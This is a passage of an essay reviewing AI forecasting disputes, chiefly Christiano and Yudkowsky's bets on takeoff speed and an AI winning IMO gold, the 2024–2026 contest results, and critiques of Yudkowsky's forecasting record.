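Yudkowsky also listed events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. The first sign would be an investment of about $50 billion in a single model, at which point he thought an onlooker should begin to weakly suspect that Christiano was right. He guessed that a $10 trillion model was perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021).

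| Sign | Where things stand |
|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years | Output is growing about 3 percent a year, and doubling it in four years would take about 19 percent a year |
| $50 billion invested in one model | Estimates for the costliest training runs of 2025 were around half a billion dollars |
| $10 trillion spent on training one model | The same estimates are about 20,000 times too small |
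| Ordinary good programmers earn $10 million a year | The median US software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024 |

None of these has a date, so the fact that they haven't happened yet is hardly evidence against Christiano. Two of them were also not his forecasts. He said he didn't expect there would ever be many programmers earning $10 million. In September he had guessed that the whole project of building transformative AI, including chips, research and data centres, would cost about $10 trillion. In November he said he didn't expect anyone to spend that much on training a single model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. The figure of 20 therefore rested on a view that Christiano didn't quite hold.

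The $50 billion sign is also hard to apply, because companies now spend tens of billions on a single data-centre campus and use it both to train many models and to run them. Meta, for example, arranged $27 billion of financing for a campus in Louisiana in October 2025. How much of that spending counts as investment in one model depends on how the costs are divided. Christiano proposed a milder test, training runs costing $1 billion, and assumed he would give it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky would, but Yudkowsky never stated one. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that runs of about that size were under way.

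When asked for signs in the other direction, Christiano named low overall growth in AI, and AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it was still small. The investment boom rules out both for now. He also named a big mismatch between what AI seemed technically able to do and what it achieved in practice, but admitted that defining this would take a lot of work.

### Bets on growth and on the end of the world

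Christiano's offer on economic growth was the closest to the real disagreement. He gave a 25 percent chance that, before 2045, there would be four consecutive years with real growth above 10 percent. The growth would count only if both men found the accounting plausible and it felt like the result of automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic. Four years at 10 percent raise output by 46 percent, so this test is easier to meet than a four-year doubling. Christiano thought slow takeoff was about 70 percent likely, so much of the gap between 70 and 25 must come from the deadline.

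Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close to leave room for four such years. Christiano suggested they could tell if growth jumped to 50 percent after a year below 10 percent, or if it became clear that AIs improving AI would transform everything first. The two would then have to agree, perhaps within days, that the world was ending, and Yudkowsky would have little time to spend the money. If the end came in seconds, he would have no time to collect it. He had made this point in September, when he said that at the very end "bets can no longer settle".

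Even a settled bet might not reveal anyone's true probabilities. Christiano said that if they were betting dollars, he would weight each outcome by how much a dollar would be worth to him in it. If he thought an event had a 25 percent chance, but money would be worth half as much to him if it happened, he should bet as though the chance were about 14 percent. Betting for reputation removes this problem, but people still have to survive to update on the result.

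The offer also mixes takeoff speed with timing. If the growth hasn't happened by 2045, Yudkowsky wins, although that would mean only that powerful AI was late. If Yudkowsky had put the chance of the growth at 5 percent, for example, four years of it would have favoured Christiano by five to one, while reaching 2045 without it would favour Yudkowsky by less than 1.3 to one. Christiano was willing to give a higher probability with a later deadline, but that would have made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. Growth is at 3 percent and 18 years remain, so the forecast is still open.

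Christiano preferred to bet through the stock market. He had put most of his wealth into AI investments, and he thought someone with Yudkowsky's view should be surprised that AI companies kept rising in value. They have risen a great deal since, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. But Yudkowsky had replied that Soares, who broadly shared his view, had bought AI companies too.

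One way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the person who expects it up front. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to pay Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, cancelled if the world ends. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of AI ending the world by then is above 50 percent. Someone who badly needed to borrow might also take it without believing in the danger.

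Cotra cited this bet as a sign that Yudkowsky had strong views about timing, but Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky had called it kind of a joke. Cotra had also said that Yudkowsky saw more than a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, and Bensinger later noted in the log that this came from a misunderstanding. So Yudkowsky had stated no timeline that could be checked, although Christiano said his timelines were generally too short. A loan like Caplan's also couldn't have tested takeoff speed, because any AI catastrophe would cancel the debt, whether it followed ten years of rapid growth or none.

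## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. It has six problems, three on each of two days, and contestants get four and a half hours a day to write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. About the top 8 percent of contestants win gold, so the score needed for a medal depends on how hard people find that year's problems.

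Christiano competed in 2008. Thirteen years later, he and Yudkowsky recorded different probabilities that an AI would win gold by 2025.

### Finding the disagreement

The bet began in the November 2021 comments under the commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", with the kind of remark Christiano had complained about. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised at all by a run of shocking headlines about automated theorem proving in 2023, followed in 2024 by an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Christiano said this would surprise him at about the 1 percent level.

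Another commenter offered a starting point by citing Metaculus, where forecasters gave an AI about an 8 percent chance of meeting the challenge by 2025 and a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16 percent, and that he would have to look into things before saying how much higher. He did not say whether Christiano's was below 16 percent, but he thought that doubling a public forecast was a little progress even if Christiano turned out to agree with him.

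Christiano disagreed and put the chance at under 4 percent by the end of 2025. His snap judgement had been that 2025 was totally out of reach. Working from his memories of 2008, he thought that simple automation without deep learning could solve 5 to 10 percent of IMO problems. He thought modest progress and a fairly serious effort might raise this to 20 to 40 percent, or one or two problems out of six, while a gold medal usually takes five.

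He then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, asking whether a very impressive theorem-proving program could have won gold in each. He thought four were probably beyond it, four were tough but possible, and two (2011 and 2015) looked within reach. Winning gold seemed much easier than he had expected. In some years four complete solutions are enough for gold, and some problems that people find very hard can be solved by long mechanical calculation, which machines do well.

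The program would also have four contests to try, and if one paper in five is friendly, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of the four papers will be. Christiano still thought somebody would have to make a serious and mostly successful effort in time to exploit a friendly paper, so he raised his estimate from 4 percent to only 8 percent. He said he deserved to lose some points for the 4 percent regardless, and admitted that other people's higher estimates had probably influenced him too.

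He kept 4 percent as his probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper, since he felt surer that this would not happen. To avoid arguing later about which problem was hardest, he wrote a rule. It would usually be problem 6, the last one on the second day. But it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangements). He wanted to avoid problems that a machine could work through mechanically.

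### The terms and their loose ends

In early February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem-proving program that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from the IMO. After the announcement, Christiano wrote down both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) and gave Yudkowsky a last chance to change his. Yudkowsky replied that he had also named several events that would be evidence for Christiano's view, but he did not change his forecast. Christiano emailed him and then treated his "at least 16 percent" as exactly 16 percent.

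The exact probability mattered because someone who says "at least 16%" can claim to have meant 30% after a win and 16% after a loss. Christiano pointed out that if Yudkowsky wanted more than a factor of two in credit for a gold medal, he should state a higher probability beforehand, so that Christiano would gain more if no AI won gold.

The event was that an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest could win gold at it, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. They staked no money. Some of the wording was loose, however. The Grand Challenge required the developers to publish the AI's code before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this a foolish obstacle that had nothing to do with technical ability, and Christiano didn't care about it either, so they dropped it. (The Metaculus forecasters were formally predicting the version that included it, though one commenter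 guessed that most of them hadn't noticed.)

The date caused more trouble. Yudkowsky had predicted that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, as shown, for example, by an AI solving past IMO problems it had not trained on. Christiano's post quoted this forecast without the part about past problems. In 2025 Christiano wrote that letting an AI attempt any historical paper at any time was obviously not what they had in mind, and that he would have given that a much higher probability. But Yudkowsky had written something close to that. Winning gold at a new contest by July 2025 is harder than solving old papers by December, so the two men were partly estimating different events, and the true gap between their probabilities may have been less than a factor of two. However, Yudkowsky had weeks to object to Christiano's wording and didn't.

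Other people then bet on how the two men would judge the result. Manifold, a site where traders bet play money, opened a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. By early 2025, traders were arguing about whether OpenAI's o3-mini model could win the bet by doing well on the 2024 exam. Christiano said he would now judge only by the 2025 contest, because the AI had to exist before the contest it entered.

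Shortly before that contest he posted detailed rules. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit. "Built before the IMO" meant that the software was written, the computers existed, and somebody had already chosen the settings. A company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won, but its system could try a hundred approaches at once if they shared the company's computing power and an automatic rule picked the answer. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He said he would have put the probability at about 10 percent if the bet had allowed attempts at the 2025 paper until the end of the year.

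### What each outcome was worth

If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16 to 8, or two to one, in favor of Yudkowsky, which is one bit of evidence. If none did, it would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one, in favor of Christiano, which is about an eighth of a bit. A reader who started evenly split between them would move to 67 percent for Yudkowsky in the first case and 52 percent for Christiano in the second.

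Before the result, readers could expect to learn very little from the bet. If Yudkowsky's 16 percent was exactly right, the bet would provide an average of 0.16 × 1 bit minus 0.84 × 0.13 bits of evidence in his favour, or about a twentieth of a bit. At that rate, reaching odds of ten to one in his favour would take 67 similar bets on average. If Christiano's 8 percent was right, reaching the same odds in Christiano's favour would take about 82.

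Christiano's change of mind in November also halved what he stood to lose, from two bits to one. If he had stayed at 4 percent, a gold would have counted four to one against him. He later remarked that the change wasn't really about AI forecasting, because he had made it within a week and without seeing any progress in AI. He had overestimated the difficulty of a task in his own field, and Yudkowsky had picked out the thing they disagreed about most.

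Christiano first wrote that a reader who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much if an AI won gold. One commenter thought this far too strong because neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. The commenter would change the weights by a factor of about 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 without one, and would want to know more than whether the AI won, since a gold in 2022, for instance, should count for more than one in 2025. Another commenter pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Christiano said that neither man's views were particularly careful, basically agreed with the objection and moved his original claim to a footnote.

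Others thought that both men's probabilities were too low. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet, for different reasons, and believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16 percent. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him instead, but he was already uneasy because he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion and his own probability to be nearer 50 percent. Another commenter gave 30 percent and, when asked why, offered only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. By the same scoring, a gold would favour this person over Christiano by 3.75 to one, nearly twice Yudkowsky's ratio, so a single bet can't show whether a successful forecast came from a good model or a lucky guess.

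The commenters also disagreed about whether a program was more likely to win gold or to solve the hardest problem, two events Christiano had separated. A former silver medallist, who had served on the jury of a contest often considered harder than the IMO, said that a gold was much more likely. Programs could already solve most geometry problems by turning them into algebra, and the jury doesn't reject such problems as long as this method would take a good contestant more than a few hours. He thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve the combinatorics problem at the end. Another commenter argued the reverse, saying that the supposedly hardest problem sometimes has a proof that a machine can find in one line. Christiano thought both points plausible.

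### What Christiano said a loss would mean

Christiano also said that a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A gold would also maybe raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that the pace of takeoff depends on social facts and engineering effort rather than on slow, smooth scaling. He said it would also lend some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict.

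These figures imply others that Christiano didn't state. Going from 30 to 50 percent raises the odds of a hard takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3, so he must have thought a gold about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be hard as if it wasn't. For an overall chance of 8 percent, that means about 13 percent with a hard takeoff and a little under 6 percent without one. His IMO forecast assuming a hard takeoff was therefore already close to Yudkowsky's. Without a gold, he should have lowered his probabilities slightly, to about 28 percent for a hard takeoff and 24 percent for transformative AI by 2040.

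He saw the bet mostly as a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked. He thought the result would reveal little about deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. It would not test trend extrapolation, because there was hardly any trend to extend, or the claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. And because theorem proving has little economic value, the result would be weak evidence about whether investors put a lot of money into important areas before takeoff.

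This list fits awkwardly with a 20-point jump in Christiano's probability of hard takeoff. When he and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, he had called it a load-bearing assumption that crowded fields progress smoothly. If a gold would not test that assumption, it is hard to see why it should matter so much to his view of takeoff. He did hedge both updates, and he said that other questions bore on the assumption directly, but that he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one on which they disagreed.

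Christiano thought a bronze or silver medal was considerably more likely than gold, at maybe 20 percent. He said Yudkowsky would get no credit for predicting one unless he gave a probability.

### The contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the other three by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days to solve the others, according to a statement quoted in *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024).

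Some readers suspected that the translators had given AlphaProof the answers, because the Lean version of problem 6 included the number that contestants had to find. Timothy Gowers, who helped assess the solutions, explained that the system had generated several hundred guesses, ruled out most with counterexamples, and then worked on a shortlist.

Since a silver didn't count and the system had gone over the time limit, the bet stayed open. But the 2024 exam tested Christiano's rule about the hardest problem. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no contestants managed. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so by his rule the hardest problem was number 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. Epoch AI wrote in a preview of the 2025 contest that AlphaProof had solved problem 6 by applying the given property repeatedly, in a long case-by-case analysis that no human would want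 to read. Christiano had meant to exclude this kind of solution.

The 2025 contest took place on 15 and 16 July. Traders on Manifold were giving an AI somewhat less than an even chance of winning gold, down from about 85 percent earlier in the year. On 19 July Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists had graded each proof and agreed on the scores.

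Two days later Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model, which explores several lines of reasoning at once, had earned the same score by solving the same five problems. The IMO's own graders marked its proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed the gold-medal score. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about the contest.

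The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about such results. He imagined a team leader who lets six students work together, submits only their best solution to each problem, and quietly withdraws if they fail. The same students might win bronze under normal rules and gold under these, so Tao would not comment on results whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. Official grading of Google's proofs addresses only part of his concern, because graders can't tell from a proof how many attempts a company made. Christiano's rules allowed a system to make many attempts in parallel and choose among them automatically. He had also promised to give companies the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week and showed no sign of having adjusted the system afterwards.

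Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the Manifold market resolved to yes. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less sure that the bet had a clear winner. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, argued that Christiano had largely been doubting that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither company's system did. But Christiano had given separate probabilities for gold and for the hardest problem, and he clearly lost on gold. He was right about the hardest problem, which by his rule was Problem 6 because it was combinatorics in 2025. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that event, so it doesn't count as a win for Christiano over him.

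In November 2021, Christiano had proposed a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put the chance at only 20 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky would say 50 percent or more, since Yudkowsky expected AI to jump past the human level. If Yudkowsky had agreed to 50, the two scores of five out of six would have favoured Christiano by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to one, cancelling about two thirds of the bit he lost.

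In July 2026 the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, became the first to announce a perfect score by an AI model, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced one for its own system. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to return their answers by a deadline. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), the investor Deedy Das then gave the same problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all four scored 42, the maximum.

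| Contest | Best AI score announced | Conditions | Hardest problem, by Christiano's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 of 42 (Google DeepMind) | Up to three days for a problem, after people translated it into Lean | Problem 3, unsolved |
| 2025 | 35 of 42 (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | Four and a half hours a day, in ordinary language | Problem 6, unsolved |
| 2026 | 42 of 42 (Huawei and Xiaohongshu) | Answers due by a deadline after the students' exam | Solved, a year too late for the bet |

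### What the gold medals test

Christiano lost the bet when language models writing ordinary prose won gold. OpenAI said its model was not built for the IMO and relied on general methods, chiefly reinforcement learning and hours of reasoning on each day's problems. Christiano had worried instead that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year with easy problems, since its makers could keep trying until such a year came along. AlphaProof, a specialised system of about that kind, came within a point of gold in 2024. He called its result a pretty good match for what he had described, and thought such performance would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 percent of years.

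Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen this route either. He got his 16 percent by doubling a public forecast, because he thought AI might suddenly succeed at theorem proving. The sequence he imagined, a year of shocking headlines and then the gold, was fairly close to what happened, only a year late. But he proposed no mechanism for it, so the result can't show that he understood better than Christiano how an AI would come to do mathematics.

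The exam did turn out to be easy. In Epoch AI's preview, Greg Burnham gave a 5 percent chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. Two models solved problem 3 within the month. But more than 15 percent of the students also solved it, the highest share for any problem 3 in ten years. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. On an ordinary exam, the same models might well have solved four of the six problems and missed gold.

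If they had, Christiano would have won the bet and gained an eighth of a bit instead of losing a whole bit, even though the models would have been just as good. By the next summer several models could solve every problem on the exam, so luck with the 2025 problems probably brought the first gold forward by a year at most. But 2025 was the last year the bet covered. A forecast that spread probability over several dates would have been less sensitive to this luck than a single yes-or-no question.

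By that measure, nearly everyone's forecast was too late. Mowshowitz quotes a series of public forecasts whose median date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano and the Metaculus forecasters of 2021, but his forecast still allowed for an 84 percent chance that it wouldn't happen by 2025. Christiano said that the field's progress by then was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

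The results don't settle whether progress was smooth. The best scores of the three years rose by seven points, or one problem, each time, as a gradualist might expect, but the systems and the conditions changed between contests, and six problems are a coarse scale. Among general language models alone, the change was more abrupt. The best public ones could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 US olympiad, which is of similar difficulty, and a few months later OpenAI's experimental model solved five at the IMO. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the result surprised many researchers at the company. One mathematician, however, thought it came when expected, because IMO contestants have about an hour and a half for each problem, and METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete had been rising toward about that length.

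In 2022 Christiano had said that the bet would not test his claim about crowded fields, because few people worked on theorem proving. That reason was weaker by 2025, because the two winners were among the best-funded AI laboratories in the world and reasoning was one of their main lines of work. His view predicts fairly smooth progress in such conditions, and the scores are at least compatible with that. He was wrong about how soon the money, and the methods it paid for, would be applied to mathematics.

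He had tied his announced increase for hard takeoff to the idea that a gold would come from engineering effort rather than scaling. The winning models depended on new training techniques, but they also owed a good deal to scaling, as Brown made clear when he described how long they thought and how much further that could go. A jump from 30 to 50 percent therefore seems too large. His increase for transformative AI by 2040 looks better founded, because a model that learns to write proofs through general training is more relevant to other work than a program that can only do geometry. Mowshowitz noted that by July 2025 many people's estimates for 2040 were already far above 40 percent.

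Some mathematicians were cautious that month about what a gold medal meant for research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College recalled that he arrived at university with an IMO gold medal but could not help the research mathematicians there. Daniel Litt called the result immensely impressive but noted that contestants spend an hour and a half on a problem, while researchers spend months or years. He still thought it pretty likely that AI would overcome many or all of the obstacles to doing research by itself within his career.

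## The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Critics had no portfolio of bets to score, so they turned to Yudkowsky's past statements. He had partly invited this in the November 2021 thread where Christiano offered to bet on anything. There, Yudkowsky claimed that he had come off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate, and told Christiano that he could start building "a track record like this" without a bet. In April 2022 he also mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, whose median date for a weak form of AGI had just moved about five years closer, for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better reasoner had anticipated six years earlier.

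Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, insists that nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. To earn prestige, a forecaster must state forecasts in advance, make them clear enough that people agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Jotto999, who forecasts on Metaculus, thought Yudkowsky had no record of this kind. The post praised his bet with Caplan and, after a reader complained, also mentioned the IMO bet.

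Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming dates because he thought doing so was harmful, feared that his stated probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions, and worried about other people's mental health. He admitted only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who keeps telling the public it is doomed does little to protect its mental health. Another commenter, adamShimi, said Yudkowsky thought there was too little evidence for a precise forecast. But a person with little evidence can give a very wide range, which is what Jotto999 was asking for.

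One commenter, lc, thought that anyone worried about AI loses by publishing a date. If the date is right, everyone will be dead, and if it is wrong, hostile people will use it to discredit the warning. This is a real drawback, but as another reader pointed out, Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with predictions of AI doom. Being vague about dates did little to protect him from ridicule and made his views harder to check.

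### Kokotajlo's defence and the Metaculus forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the post accused Yudkowsky of something he hadn't said. If Yudkowsky had claimed a better forecasting record than Metaculus, Kokotajlo would have laughed at him. But Kokotajlo read him as claiming only to reason better about AI, which a person can believe without having much of a record. Kokotajlo believed the same of his own AGI forecasts, while agreeing that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them. Jotto999 accepted part of this and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post. (Kokotajlo also called Yudkowsky rude and obnoxious, and saw no altruistic purpose in the tweets.)

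Kokotajlo also thought the criticism of Metaculus was correct. A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their own probabilities will move, because anyone who expects to be more confident next year has a reason to be more confident now. In May 2022 the Metaculus date moved again after DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Gato only combined methods that researchers had already published, so Kokotajlo thought the forecasters should have updated before the announcement.

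David Johnston, who had forecast on that question, gave a good answer. The question was when a single system would pass both language tests and a game-playing test. Johnston had mostly doubted that anyone would bother to build such a system, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato showed that someone would. His update was about what researchers would choose to work on, so he could have been right to change his forecast even if Yudkowsky was right not to change his mind about AI.

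Yudkowsky replied that his April tweet had implicitly predicted another move by wondering what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years. The forecast moved within a month, and he called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre objected that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was merely asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten the tweet. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that these medians are volatile, and gave an 80 percent chance that the median on the site's general AI question would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years. If a similar chance applied in April, even complete certainty would have given Yudkowsky a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to one. The median on the general AI question went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038, so the direction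 was not as predictable as Yudkowsky had suggested.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that Yudkowsky had said only that Metaculus was wrong on one very hard question, which is not a strange thing to think. Christiano thought this description was unreasonable. He quoted the remark about people "caught flatfooted" and said that Yudkowsky had often claimed to predict better than others and had used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. Kokotajlo's defence therefore covers the tweets well enough, but not the argument with Christiano, in which Yudkowsky himself had used the words "track record".

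### Garfinkel's examples

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), Ben Garfinkel asked how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's opinion that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, put the risk this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He thought people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

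The answer makes a practical difference. In the replies, Rohin Shah considered work to prevent pandemics that could cause human extinction. Such work matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. Someone who thinks AI has a 95 percent chance of doing so should value the work at a twentieth of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent should value it almost as much as they otherwise would.

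Garfinkel gave five examples of predictions or arguments in which he thought Yudkowsky had been too confident.

| When | What Yudkowsky believed | A reply in his defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–99 | Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and, by default, wipe out humanity | He wrote most of the essay at 17, and the field's leading figure, Eric Drexler, was also giving dates of about 2013 to 2015 |
| 2001 | His small institute would build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | He called the date only a guess |
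| 2008 | A small team with little computing power could build an AI that soon took over the world | Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, still thought this roughly right |
| Early 2010s | The case for AI catastrophe justified a probability of around 50 percent | Habryka put the probability above 50 percent himself |
| 2016 | Theorems about expected utility give a strong reason to fear advanced AI | Shah thought Yudkowsky might have had a better version of the argument in mind |

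Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky had repeatedly disowned his views from before about 2002 and still held the other three. Critics can say those three are wrong, but they can't also blame him for failing to admit errors he doesn't believe he made.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that, a few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked the first examples that came to mind. When he realised he couldn't show they were representative, he dropped the general claim and added warnings. He also conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about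 how much to trust Yudkowsky, and said he might remove the example about expected utility.

Habryka compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's high-school essay. That seems too generous, because Yudkowsky acted on his belief by helping to found the institute that later became MIRI. The institute first set out to build a superintelligence quickly, which Garfinkel understood to be largely a response to the danger of nanotechnology. But Habryka was right that the two clear failures came from the same early period. Garfinkel's essay therefore shows two early failures and three later claims that people still dispute, rather than a run of failures across Yudkowsky's career.

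One commenter argued that nobody should learn anything from the failed prediction of extinction, because nobody would have been alive to notice if it had come true. Another replied with a story about two captives, one of whom is 99 percent sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50 percent chance of exploding each minute. The commenter argued that after 12 hours without an explosion, the other captive should clearly doubt him, even though neither could have survived to observe one. The first commenter conceded.

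Richard Ngo objected to the conclusion. He thought that Yudkowsky was often overconfident but was also one of the few people to have broken new ground on a very hard subject, and that a mixed record comes with such work. Ngo would use Yudkowsky's views mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought this was a separate matter from whether his probabilities were accurate.

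Gwern Branwen thought Yudkowsky deserved credit because many researchers had come to share a concern that he held almost alone in the 1990s. Garfinkel replied with an imaginary forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invades Ukraine, others raise their estimates, but to a figure still much nearer zero. The forecaster was early and may have noticed something others missed, but the others' revisions don't show that 50 percent was a good estimate. The same applies to AI catastrophe, since many people moved towards Yudkowsky's view without reaching his level of certainty.

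### The charge of a double standard

After Jotto999 shared Garfinkel's essay on Twitter, Bensinger complained that Jotto999 had accepted only scored forecasts as a track record when Yudkowsky cited his loosely stated successes, but seemed to drop that rule when Garfinkel cited loosely stated failures. Bensinger preferred to count both as part of a track record. He thought it would be odd to exclude the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries, or his bad arguments for large doses of vitamin C, from Pauling's record because they weren't probabilities.

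Jotto999 answered that neither Yudkowsky's successes nor Garfinkel's list was a real forecasting record, but that if someone without a record suggests he has anticipated events well, others may point out statements of his that look wrong, as they would with a pundit.

If someone claims to see the future of technology clearly, a few bad mistakes count heavily against that claim, while a few successes do little to establish it. The nanotechnology prediction is therefore fair evidence about whether Yudkowsky has that ability. But Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky deserves no more trust than other serious researchers, and that comparison requires looking at Yudkowsky's successes and the other researchers' mistakes as well. For that comparison, Bensinger was right that loose evidence should count for both successes and mistakes or for neither.

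He also thought that scored forecasts of AI benchmarks would supply only about 1 to 10 percent of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about AGI. The rest would come from the quality of the person's arguments and how well they fit what is already known. People who disagree about AGI mostly also disagree about which arguments are good, so this leaves plenty of room for disagreement about who reasons well.

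### How critics scored the 2008 debate

Yudkowsky's main example of his own success was his debate with Robin Hanson, often called the FOOM debate after a nickname for the sudden rise of a self-improving AI. The two argued at length in blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky imagined an ordinary-looking AI team that adds a few deep insights to published research and builds, in its basement, an AI that can reprogram itself and quickly becomes far more capable than the rest of the world. Hanson thought AI would grow more as economies do, through many small improvements spread across many organisations, so that no single project would get far ahead. He expected a machine's abilities to depend heavily on how much it knew, and thought software copies of human brains would probably come before AI designed from scratch.

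By 2022 critics could compare some of these claims with events. Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, pointed out that Hanson had expected AIs to use CYC, a huge hand-entered database of common-sense facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing. Large language models learn from ordinary writing, so this was plainly wrong. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Davis counted both against Hanson but warned that deciding afterwards who was less surprised by events is too subjective to be a forecasting record.

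Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better than Hanson on how soon AI would become powerful, and on whether general methods would beat separate engineering for each field. Hanson had estimated progress by asking experts how far their fields had come towards human ability. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, said that research on analogies had covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 400 years. Christiano gave an OpenAI language model ten letter puzzles from Mitchell's research, and it got nine right.

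Christiano also counted several things against Yudkowsky, including the pace of AI progress. Yudkowsky had argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and a person, which suggests that AI should pass quickly through the human range. Christiano thought AI was taking a long time to go from mediocre to excellent human performance in one field after another. A commenter suggested that this was because language models imitate average writing, but Christiano replied that game-playing programs had also been mediocre for a long time.

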